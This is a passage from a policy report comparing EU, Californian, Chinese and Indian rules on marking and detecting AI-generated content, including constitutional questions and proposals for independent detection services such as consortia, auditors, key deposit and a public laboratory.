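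On request, users must be able to download a digitally signed copy of the result with a hash of the file, an identifier for the detector and the time. Such a record would have helped The Intercept after Gemini gave it three different answers about the White House arrest photo. It would have proved to Google what Gemini first answered, but not which answer was right. The record covers one exact file, so a reporter has to keep the copy that was checked.

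The signatory must delete an uploaded file immediately after the check and use it for nothing else, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as security and feedback. This reduces the risk that Google or OpenAI learns what a newsroom is investigating, but some risk remains because a provider may keep limited traffic logs for security, and a portal that requires an account can still record who ran a check and when.

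The Code sets no numerical limit for errors. Signatories must demonstrate "low error rates" on varied material and test whether marks withstand ordinary changes such as compression, cropping and screenshots, as well as deliberate removal and forgery. They use their own benchmarks until recognized ones exist. Cropping often defeated Meta's preview detector in Reuters' July test. Whether a similar result today would violate the Code depends on what an authority considers technically feasible. The company still chooses its detection threshold, which determines how many people it wrongly flags.

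#### When a detector closes

A signatory may retire a detector if it provides a replacement that works at least as well and still reads the old marks. If the company closes or stops, it must make its own detector available to the supervisory authorities, under confidentiality safeguards, so they can check older content where necessary. A watermark detector would be useless to them without the key or a working service that holds it.

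This keeps years of marked files checkable if a provider goes bankrupt. It also moves control from a company to the state, because the Code doesn't require the authorities to run checks for journalists. A newsroom that wants to test an old file from a defunct provider may have to ask an official, who may work for the government that the story is about.

#### Four routes to interoperability

Metadata already has a common standard, and signatories must use it. For watermarks, they must make their detectors work together by February 2, 2027, by at least one of four routes:

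1. a public, standard access method through which one tool can send a file to several providers' detectors and interpret the answers
2. a publicly readable signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use
3. a shared detector run by a consortium that any other signatory can join
4. another solution that achieves comparable interoperability

The routes differ in accuracy as well as convenience. A tool that sends every file to every provider's detector is exposed to false alarms from all of them, as in Hof's example of a hundred providers, while a signpost directs the tool to a single detector. But a signpost that everyone can read is also easier for a forger to find, copy or erase, and if it is erased, the tool must go back to trying every detector. The Code calls for safeguards against misuse but does not specify any.

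A shared detector saves journalists from checking several websites, but whoever runs it gains some of the power that individual providers have now. Google's portal could qualify as the third route only if it were the work of a consortium open to other signatories, and today Google decides whose marks it reads. Because each signatory can choose a different route, they could also be split into two or three incompatible groups at the deadline, each formally compliant.

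### Who has signed

The European Commission's list of signatories, updated on November 18, 2026, has 266 organizations, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 signed the section on marking and detection. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French company Mistral, the Canadian company Cohere, and two German companies, Aleph Alpha and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. The video company Synthesia and the voice-cloning company Resemble AI also signed.

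xAI, Midjourney, ByteDance and TikTok were still missing. So were Adobe, Amazon, Apple and NVIDIA. The absence of Adobe is striking because it helped found C2PA, and that of NVIDIA because its marks are already readable in Google's portal, so a company can take part in a shared system without accepting the Code's other terms.

Companies can decline to sign the Code without violating Article 50(2), but they must still obey the article and show that their own methods are adequate. The Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and may have to compare their measures with the Code's. A fact-checker with a suspicious video from xAI's Grok can therefore expect the law to require some means of detection, but xAI hasn't promised unlimited free checks, a signed result, immediate deletion or a working link to other detectors by February. Signatories can also withdraw by letter,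 and each must accept its section of the Code as a whole, so a company that dislikes one promise has to give up all the promises in that section.

Providers in Europe must now mark most of their output and offer detection, but they still decide how strict the detection threshold is, which experts may check text, and how to respond when someone disputes a result. They do not have to answer a journalist's questions beyond what the detector reports. Platforms have even more freedom, because the guidelines and the Code only encourage them to preserve marks. However, a signatory whose AI system transforms a marked file must try to keep the existing metadata.

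### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed the AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. A second law, AB 853, postponed the act's start to August 2, 2026, the day the European duty began, and extended it to other companies. The two regimes influenced each other. In a California State Senate release, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the European group on marking credited the California law with an "instrumental role" in their negotiations.

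The California AI Transparency Act applies to providers of generative systems that people in California can access and that have more than a million monthly visitors or users. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer users the option of a visible one. The hidden disclosure must contain the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as technically feasible and reasonable. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, a system that generates text can count toward the threshold, but its text needs no mark.

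The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) also requires each provider to run a free public detector. The detector must let users check whether that provider's system created or altered a file, and must show any provenance data it finds about the system. It must accept uploads and links and work through a programming interface, so a newsroom could build it into its own software. The provider may restrict access only within reason, to address demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of its system. Unlike the European Code, the Act gives police, journalists and researchers no special privileges, and it doesn't guarantee unlimited checks.

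The Act separates data about the system from data that could identify a person. The public detector must not reveal identifying data, and the provider must not retain it from files that people submit. The compulsory unique identifier could still help trace a user, depending on what the provider chooses to log. The Act doesn't forbid a provider from storing the identifier with the account that requested the picture and looking up the user years later. If it does store them together, the police can use the subpoenas and warrants that apply to other customer records to get this information.

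Starting in 2027, the Act will cover the platforms that now delete signed metadata. Platforms with more than two million monthly users will have to check for provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body, tell users when it exists, and not knowingly remove it. Websites that host generative systems for download will be barred from knowingly offering any that omit the required disclosures. In 2028, makers of cameras, phones and recorders will have to offer similar marking on new devices. The platform duty also gives private standard-setters more influence. Most of the qualifying data today follows C2PA's specification, so its steering committee's decisions about the format could affect what platforms must show in California.

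State and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that had no detector for 100 days could face $500,000 for that failure, a trivial sum for Google or OpenAI, though unmarked files could add violations. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that private people can't sue under the Act, so a journalist locked out of a provider's detector has to persuade a government lawyer to act. The rules may also change, since lawmakers were considering amendments to several of them when the Act took effect.

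### China's labeling measures

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 1, 2025, rely mainly on labels that everyone can see. Four agencies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security. Providers must add a visible or audible label to text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes that could confuse the public. They must also state in the file's metadata that AI made the content, and include the provider's name or code and a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

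Platforms must check uploads for this metadata. If the metadata identifies a file as synthetic, the platform labels it as synthetic. If the metadata is missing but the user declares that AI made the file, the platform labels it as possibly synthetic. If the platform finds neither, but its software detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it must label the file as suspected to be synthetic. A forensic classifier's guess therefore has legal consequences for the person who posted the file, and a false positive on a genuine protest video would discredit it on the platform. The measures do not give the public a right to run a detector and compare the result.

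The provider can look up the reference number, but a viewer can't. Earlier Chinese rules on synthetic media, in force since 2023, require providers to verify users' real identities, normally through a phone or identity number, and to keep logs. If a provider records who requested each numbered item, police can trace a file to a named person without needing a watermark. Users may ask for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labeling it themselves, and the provider must then keep a log of who received it for at least six months.

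A Chinese provider therefore must label AI-generated media and has little freedom to avoid learning who its users are. It keeps control of its detection software, and the measures don't require it to answer journalists' questions. The agencies enforce the measures under existing internet and data laws, which also let them order companies to correct their practices. An official who wants content labeled or a user identified thus has little need for the informal pressure that American courts try to limit.

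### India's 2026 rules

India's amended rules for online intermediaries, the companies that host or transmit other people's content, took effect on February 20, 2026. The amendments cover audio and visual material that shows a person or event in a way likely to pass for genuine. They exempt routine editing and don't require labels on text. A service that lets people create such material must label it prominently and, as far as technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, including a unique identifier. The service may not let users remove the label or the metadata. An October 2025 draft would have required the label to cover at least 10% of an image, but the government dropped that requirement.

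Social media services with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether a file is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label the file if it is. The services choose the detection software and the threshold for applying a label. Neither they nor the providers have to give the public access to a detector, so a user whose real footage is labeled synthetic may not be able to test it with the same tool.

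The identifier is meant to show which service's software made the file, but the rules also connect labeling with identifying people. Services must warn users that illegal synthetic content can lead to the disclosure of their identity to a victim, in accordance with the law. This may help someone whose face appears in a sexual deepfake more than any European or Californian provision, because it addresses who made the file. An anonymous satirist's protection depends heavily on how carefully the company checks that a complaint is genuine.

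A company that breaks the rules risks losing its legal immunity for what users post. The same amendment cut the time for obeying a government or court order to remove content from 36 hours to three. Together, these rules give companies good reason to label and remove material when in doubt, and three hours leaves little time to check a file carefully or contact the person who posted it.

The table compares how the four regimes treat decisions that companies used to make freely. The European column includes the Code's terms, which bind only signatories.

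| Decision | European Union | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to mark | Duty for images, audio, video and text | Duty for images, audio and video | Duty, including text, with visible labels | Duty for realistic audio and visual material |
| Who may check | The public; text detectors may be limited to experts | The public, except for text | Company decides | Company decides |
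| What a check or label reveals | AI origin; signatories also show the type of evidence | Data about the system, but no personal data | Platform labels content as synthetic, possibly synthetic or suspected | A label that the content is synthetic |
| Whether to trace users | Logs optional; marking shouldn't process the creator's identity | Identifier compulsory; link to an account optional | Reference number compulsory; providers verify identities and keep logs | Identifier for the service compulsory; victims may learn a user's identity under the law |
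| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation per day | Existing internet and data laws | Loss of immunity for users' content |

### Can American states compel disclosure?

California's regime faces the most serious constitutional question of the four. The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, so a law that makes a company say something usually has to pass strict scrutiny, a test few laws meet. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and burdens no more speech than necessary.

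The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require that disclosure. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

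*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed how narrow the *Zauderer* exception can be. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the exception didn't cover the notice, because it concerned the state's services and because abortion is controversial. California also required unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no license. Although this was a fact about their own service, the Court found the rule unjustified and too burdensome. For example, a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

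In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges held that the reports weren't commercial speech and would force a company to take positions on contested political subjects. They applied strict scrutiny and found that the law probably failed it. The state settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions.

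*Kohls v. Bonta* concerned AI labels directly. Christopher Kohls made a parody campaign video with a synthetic version of Kamala Harris's voice. California then passed a law against deceptive election content that exempted parody only if it carried a label in large type. In October 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, noting that the label would have filled Kohls's screen. In August 2025 he struck the law down under the First Amendment. He also struck down a companion law that required platforms to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for users' posts.

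The AI Transparency Act avoids the worst of these problems. Its hidden disclosure contains the name of the tool's maker, the tool's version and the time it ran. These are facts about the provider's own product, and they take no space on the screen. Users choose whether to add a visible label, so a parodist in Kohls's position wouldn't have to spoil the joke. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit also applied *Zauderer* outside advertising when it upheld a California city's requirement that phone shops tell buyers about radiation guidelines.

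A challenger could reply that a cartoon made with AI, unlike a sales notice, is the cartoonist's speech, and that the Act adds a statement to it that the cartoonist can't refuse. The unique identifier strengthens this objection because it could help unmask the speaker, and *McIntyre* protects anonymous political speech. California's best answer is that the mark names only the tool and that police still need legal process to learn the user's name. That answer would be stronger if the Act limited how long providers may keep the link between an identifier and an account.

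The platform duty that starts in 2027 is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. The state will require a company to display information about other people's posts, and *Moody* treated a platform's choices about labeling posts as generally expressive. *Zauderer* covers only factual statements, so the legal defense of the duty depends partly on the accuracy of the information displayed. Requiring platforms to display signed metadata, which they can verify and quote, is easier to defend than requiring them to display the results of a classifier that sometimes flags real videos as AI-generated.

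A newer case suggests that courts may be more tolerant of required disclosures about AI products than of required reports about political speech. In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to block a state law while xAI's challenge to it continues. The law makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data, and xAI had argued that it compelled speech and exposed trade secrets. The decision binds no other court and doesn't concern marks or detectors.

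The federal government could also challenge the Act. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to identify those that compel disclosure in ways that violate the First Amendment. California may therefore have to defend its law even if every provider complies.

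## Proposals for independent detection and provenance services

European and Californian law now requires large providers to offer a way to identify their output, but each provider still sets its own detection threshold, keeps its own keys and handles complaints about its own errors. Researchers have proposed giving some of these jobs to outside parties. Their designs range from a single search form that queries the existing company detectors to a public laboratory that would examine files for newspapers and judges. Most of these designs have not been built, so much of the evidence about them comes from older systems that faced similar problems.

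### No release without a detector

The oldest proposal would leave detectors with AI companies but make them mandatory. Experts convened by the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative, published a first version in July 2023, *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues refined it that October in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (2023). A company would have to demonstrate a reliable detector for a model's output before releasing the model to the public, and then let everyone use the detector for free. They argued that the telltale traces in AI content fade as generators improve, so reliable detection will come to depend on something the maker does when the content is generated, and the maker should therefore bear the burden.

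The rule proposed by Knott and colleagues would not require a particular technique. A company could watermark its output, or keep a private log of everything the model produced and compare suspect files with it, much as a plagiarism checker compares essays. The rule would cover the few companies that build the underlying models, but not the many apps built on top of them. They left the acceptable error rate to whoever interpreted the law, since it would change as attacks improved.

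A year later, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* that the proposal had influenced new rules for providers, chiefly the EU's AI Act. The Act requires detectable output, and the Code of Practice adds the free detector. Neither requires a company to prove before launch that its detector works. Under the rule proposed in 2023, Anthropic could not have marked Claude's text for weeks before any outsider could check it, and Meta would have had to show in advance how well its image detector worked on cropped images.

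The 2024 paper also predicted that marking built for Europe would spread elsewhere, because companies tend to run the same generator everywhere. So far the prediction has held for Anthropic, which marks text worldwide, but not for OpenAI, which by default marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU.

Progress has been slower in the United States. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 43 American and European bills and laws on marking AI content, mostly American, from 2022 to the start of 2025. Thirty-six were failed bills and seven had become law. Most bills on any subject fail, so the ratio proves little, but six of the texts didn't define AI. Fábrega and colleagues expect companies to put marking behind other priorities unless pressed, and add that government action could also make independent testing of these tools possible.

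### What a company can supply alone

Nemecek and colleagues start from the disputes about text watermarks that nobody outside the companies can settle, and list five things that would settle them:

1. **Matched outputs and a scored detector.** The provider releases answers from its real product with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports its score and the threshold for a verdict.
2. **Published settings.** The provider discloses which version of the method it runs, how strongly, and whether it switches the mark off where the next word is predictable. If it does, it gives the share of each kind of content that goes unmarked.
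3. **Audits.** An accredited body inspects how the provider creates and assigns keys. The provider guarantees error rates, and people can dispute an attribution without relying on the provider alone.
4. **A test protocol.** Everyone measures detectors on the same text lengths, attacks and false-positive rates, and reports results by language and type of content.
5. **A shared interface.** One form submits a text to every provider's detector and returns a score with stated error rates.

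A company can meet the first two requirements by itself. Nemecek and colleagues argue that publishing the settings is safe, because the settings reveal nothing about the key, and attacks that remove watermarks don't use them. Publishing scores is riskier, because Milis and colleagues found that scores help forgers. A company that wanted to share scores only with accredited outsiders would need an accrediting body, which doesn't exist yet.

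No single company can provide the last three. The two candidates to supply the protocol are NIST, the US standards agency, and the European Commission. NIST has published guidance on evaluating watermarks, and the Commission may impose common rules if it finds the Code of Practice inadequate, but neither has produced a test specific enough to run.

### One form over many detectors

The shared interface is the most modest of the independent designs. Knott and colleagues suggested that a company, a non-profit, an international regulator or the AI companies themselves could run it. A journalist would upload a file once, and the service would pass it to each provider's detector and collect the answers. Providers would keep their keys and pay for their own detectors, so the operator would need little funding. Anyone could use the service to check images, but only approved experts could check text.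 Anyone who disputed a result would still have to complain to the provider, because the operator could only forward complaints.

The interface would save time but leave most of the power with the providers. Its records might be its main contribution to independence. An operator that kept a signed copy of every answer could show that a provider had changed its verdict on the same file, as happened with Gemini and the White House photo, or had begun refusing one newsroom's requests. The Code's interoperability deadline is in February 2027, when it will become clear whether the providers have built anything like the interface.

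*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) assumes a stronger version of the service that tests each submission against the keys of all registered providers. At about 40 milliseconds per key, checking every major provider takes less than a second. False alarms are the harder problem because they add up across keys. With 20 keys, keeping the total false alarm rate at 1% would require a rate of about 0.05% per key.

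The paper compares this service to Content ID, YouTube's system for matching uploads against copyright owners' files. Content ID's appeals process is flawed because a person who disputes a match must first convince the company that claimed it. By YouTube's figures for the first half of 2021, uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of about 722 million claims and won 60% of those disputes. Some uploaders who didn't dispute a claim probably also had a good case. A registry that let each provider judge complaints about its own key would have the same flaw.

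### A detector that companies run together

The members of a consortium would pay dues and run one detector that reads all their marks, either by pooling their keys or by each running a part of the system. A committee of members would decide who may query it and would hear disputes. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up a similar arrangement for terrorist propaganda in 2017, when they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which maintains a shared database of hashes. A member that finds a terrorist video can add its hash, and the others can find copies without exchanging the video. Each member decides what to do about a match.

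GIFCT is now a separate non-profit. Member companies sit on its governing board, while the governments and outside experts on its advisory committee can only advise. Researchers and the public can't inspect what the database contains. The original categories relied on a United Nations sanctions list dominated by Islamist groups, and a human-rights assessment that GIFCT commissioned warned in 2021 about this focus's effect on Muslim communities. GIFCT has since widened the categories. Someone whose news footage matches a hash by mistake has to appeal to each platform separately.

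Meta's matching system shows how one error in a shared list can spread. Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images, and its software then removed the cartoon wherever people posted it. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until Meta's Oversight Board took up the case. A consortium detector would need an appeals process that corrects the shared record for everyone and is decided by people from outside the member companies. C2PA's charter doesn't provide for such outside reviewers.

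### Auditors and public logs

An auditor would assess the provider's system and wouldn't accept individual files from the public. It would inspect the keys, measure the error rates and publish a report. The provider or a levy would fund the audit. A student accused of using AI could cite the audited error rate, but the auditor wouldn't rule on the essay.

Auditors might not need the key to detect a watermark. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider give a certified auditor access to its model with a switch that turns the watermark on or off. The auditor first collects many answers with and without the watermark and trains a separate model to tell them apart. To check a suspect text, the auditor has the provider's model continue the text's opening words several times with the watermark and several times without.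 The auditor then measures which group the suspect text resembles more, both in the trained model's internal representation and in how predictable the words are, and combines the measurements into one score.

The method was almost perfect at 100 tokens for watermarks that strongly change word choice. Watermarks designed to leave the text's overall statistics unchanged, the type Google uses, required longer passages. The auditor also does not have the user's original prompt. In a pilot with 50 pairs of texts, having another AI guess the prompt raised the ranking score from about 0.90 to 0.975, where 0.5 is chance.

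The provider still decides which answers to mark, so it could mark the auditor's answers and leave customers' answers unmarked. An auditor would have to buy some output anonymously to detect this. The method also can't show whether customers have separate keys, so someone would still have to inspect the key store.

Audits alone have failed in the similar system of website certificates. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority that had passed its audits, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one of them to intercept the Google traffic of people in Iran. Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that let anyone add certificates and make any deletion detectable. Chrome and Safari reject new certificates that don't appear in approved logs. In 2015 the logs exposed certificates that Symantec had issued for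 google.com without Google's knowledge, and browsers later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

Google, Cloudflare and several certificate companies run the logs, but browser makers decide which logs count. The system has had technical failures, including a log that became unusable in 2021 after a single bit flipped. Public logs also help only if someone reads them. Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued unauthorized certificates for an internet address belonging to Cloudflare. The certificates sat in the logs for more than a year before anyone raised the alarm in September 2025, although Cloudflare itself runs logs and a monitoring service.

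A watermark log could list each key's dates of use, its settings, and a cryptographic commitment that fixes the key without revealing it. Luan and colleagues already require a signed record of this kind in VOW. A provider that secretly gave each customer a separate key would have to log millions of keys or leave them out. Browsers enforce certificate logs by refusing unlogged certificates, but nothing comparable stops a provider from marking text with an unlogged key. Auditors would therefore need to compare the log with the keys in use.

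### Keys on deposit

A provider could also deposit its keys with a regulator or neutral body, which would run the detector itself. This would reduce the provider's control more than any of the designs above. The provider couldn't deny access to a newsroom that criticized it or loosen the threshold after an embarrassing result, and its bankruptcy wouldn't make the keys unavailable. The body would set the access rules and rerun disputed checks, and a court could review its decisions. Taxes or a levy on providers would fund it.

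Detecting a watermark in an old file takes more than a deposited key. Phan and colleagues recommend recording the detector, dates of validity, compatible models and calibration for each version of a watermark. Companies also replace their keys. If 20 providers each changed keys every three months, the body would hold 400 keys after five years. Checking one text against all of them would take about 16 seconds. To keep total false alarms at 1%, each key could produce only one false match in 40,000 texts. Knowing roughly when someone wrote the text would shorten the search.

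The holder of the keys could also abuse them. Susser and colleagues note that with most current watermarks, whoever has the detection key can forge the mark. In 1993 the US government tried a different kind of key deposit with the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. A researcher soon showed that users could get around the deposit, industry rejected the chip, and the government abandoned it within a few years. In 2011 attackers stole data behind the SecurID login tokens sold by the security company RSA, which had to offer its customers replacements.

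### A public laboratory for newsrooms and courts

The most ambitious design is a publicly funded service whose examiners write a report on a disputed file. They would query the company detectors, check signed metadata, run forensic classifiers and look for earlier copies. The Code already promises media organizations and researchers free, unlimited checks with the company detectors. The service wouldn't need any keys. Newsrooms and courts could submit files, and a more generous version would also accept them from people accused because of a detector's result. A second examiner would review disputes, and in court the other side could cross-examine the expert. Susser and colleagues consider courts better equipped than schools to handle statistical evidence, since lawyers and opposing experts can explain and contest it. The human-rights group WITNESS runs a small, similar service that passes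 suspicious recordings from fact-checkers to a network of forensic specialists.

NCMEC, which keeps lists of hashes of known child abuse images, is the closest precedent for a publicly funded body that keeps a sensitive list. It is a private non-profit, but Congress assigned it its role and the Justice Department provides much of its funding. Its staff review images before adding them, and an outside firm later checked the list and confirmed 99.99% of the files. Companies decide how to use the lists, and some use them badly, as Amazon did when it set a loose matching threshold. A laboratory's careful findings could be misused in the same way if platforms applied them automatically to every similar file.

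### Counting instead of judging

Many of these difficulties arise because the services judge files one at a time. In August 2026, Susser and colleagues proposed platform-wide counts of AI-generated content, which would avoid these difficulties. A streaming service could publish the share of synthetic music by genre or by royalty pool, and a university could measure AI use in coursework without accusing any student. Susser and colleagues also discuss a large preprint server that stopped accepting unreviewed computer science surveys because its operators had the impression that too many were AI-written. Watermarks could have provided a count.

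Counting watermarked items gives people less reason to remove the watermark, since nobody faces a penalty, and it requires no appeals process. Susser and colleagues expect companies to resist it less than labels on single items. But the count requires a representative sample that only the platform can supply, and a reporter can't use it to check a particular picture. Susser and colleagues also warn that governments may like watermarks because they are cheap, and then neglect the harder question of what to do about the results. Knott and colleagues had already asked social media companies to publish similar totals, including changes around elections.

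### Objections and replies

A shared service gives attackers a single target. The danger is greatest when keys are deposited with the service or pooled in a consortium, because a thief could forge every member's mark and cast doubt on genuine detections. Supporters answer that tamper-resistant hardware can run a check without releasing the key, that software can divide a key among several holders, and that providers can publish a detector for only half of a split key. These measures make theft harder, but once a key leaks, a detection can be trusted only if there is evidence that the file existed before the theft. A shared form holds no keys, but forgers could use it to practice against every detector at once, so it would need limits on queries. The form and the laboratory would both receive journalists' unpublished files, and both could follow the Code in deleting them immediately. An auditor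 using the method of Wang and colleagues avoids holding keys, but its trained model would interest anyone who wants to remove a mark.

Governments could take over the service. A regulator holding the keys could mark a genuine photograph of a police beating as AI-made, or scan dissidents' writing in bulk. Huang and colleagues propose limiting keys to certain kinds of content, which would restrict the scanning. Auditors depend on whoever accredits them, and one of the researchers who proposed the switch-based design works at China's national computer emergency center. A consortium or a shared form of the service is less exposed to takeover but, like any company, can give in to private government pressure.

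Government ties also bring legal duties. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that NCMEC was a government body or acted as an agent of one, so the Fourth Amendment applied when it opened a user's email. A public laboratory in the United States would likewise have to respect the Constitution directly, and people it silenced wouldn't have to prove that an official had coerced a private company. Sharing control across borders could also help. When Apple planned in 2021 to scan photos for abuse images, it promised to include a hash only if child-safety groups in at least two countries had supplied it, so that no single government could add a target. Apple dropped the plan after an outcry over privacy, so nobody knows how well the safeguard would have worked.

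Examiners would cost an independent service far more than computing. A registry that tested a million texts a day against 20 keys at 40 milliseconds each would need only about ten processors running continuously, but a laboratory that received 50 difficult files a day, each taking half a day to examine, would need 25 examiners. To meet the cost of detectors, Knott and colleagues suggest advertising, shared open-source tools and public money, and they ask critics to consider the harm to society of having no reliable detection. The 2024 paper adds that governments could help small companies. A consortium could charge dues and auditors could charge fees, but both would depend on the companies they serve or inspect. Relying on donors is no safer. TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that combined the results of many forensic tools for journalists free of charge during the 2024 US election, closed in January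 2025 and left its software for others to use.

Designs that rely on watermarks cannot detect the output of a downloaded model whose user has deleted the marking code. Knott and colleagues respond that most such models descend from a few well-known ones, whose makers could build in marking, make it hard to remove and require it in the license. In 2024 they also called for a ban on openly releasing the most capable models. None of the four regimes described earlier has adopted such a ban, though California's rule for hosting sites is a partial step toward one. Susser and colleagues respond that a few companies generate most AI content, so unmarked models would hardly distort an estimate of the total. That may be right, but a forger making one important fake can choose an unmarked model. Only the laboratory could then help, and its classifiers give weaker evidence than watermarks do.

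Wrong verdicts can ruin people, and whoever issues one may be liable. In the United States, Section 230 would probably protect a form that only relays the providers' answers. A consortium, key holder or laboratory would be issuing its own statements, and an auditor could face claims from people who relied on a mistaken report. Fear of lawsuits could make any of them so cautious that its answers became useless. Supporters would reduce the risk by keeping false positives low, as Knott and colleagues recommend, and by reporting a score with its error rate instead of a finding of fact. Congress took a different approach with NCMEC, giving it limited immunity from lawsuits. Immunity without a good appeals process would leave victims of mistakes worse off than they are today, so a legislature that grants immunity should require an appeals process in the same law.

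| Design | Independence | Coverage | Security | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector as a condition of release | Low: the provider builds and runs it | Output of each provider that must comply | Keys stay with the provider | To the provider |
| Shared form over company detectors | Low: providers still produce the verdicts | All connected providers | No pooled keys, but a convenient place to practice forgery | To the provider, with a neutral record of the answers |
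| Consortium detector | Independent of any one company, but not of the industry | Members' marks | Pooled keys are a rich target | To the members, unless outsiders decide |
| Accredited auditors | High on keys and error rates if the accrediting body is independent | Providers that admit auditors | Checks of detection may need no key; inspecting key storage does | None for single files, though audited error rates support a challenge |
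| Keys on deposit | High toward companies, low toward the state unless several bodies share control | All depositors, including companies that have closed | Worst case: a thief or the holder can forge every mark | To the body, then a court |
| Public laboratory | High if the law protects its budget and appointments | Widest, with weak evidence on downloaded models | No keys, but many confidential files | To a second examiner, then a court |
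| Counting AI content on a platform | Depends on who draws the sample | Marked content on cooperating platforms | A leaked key could distort totals | Not needed, since nobody is accused |
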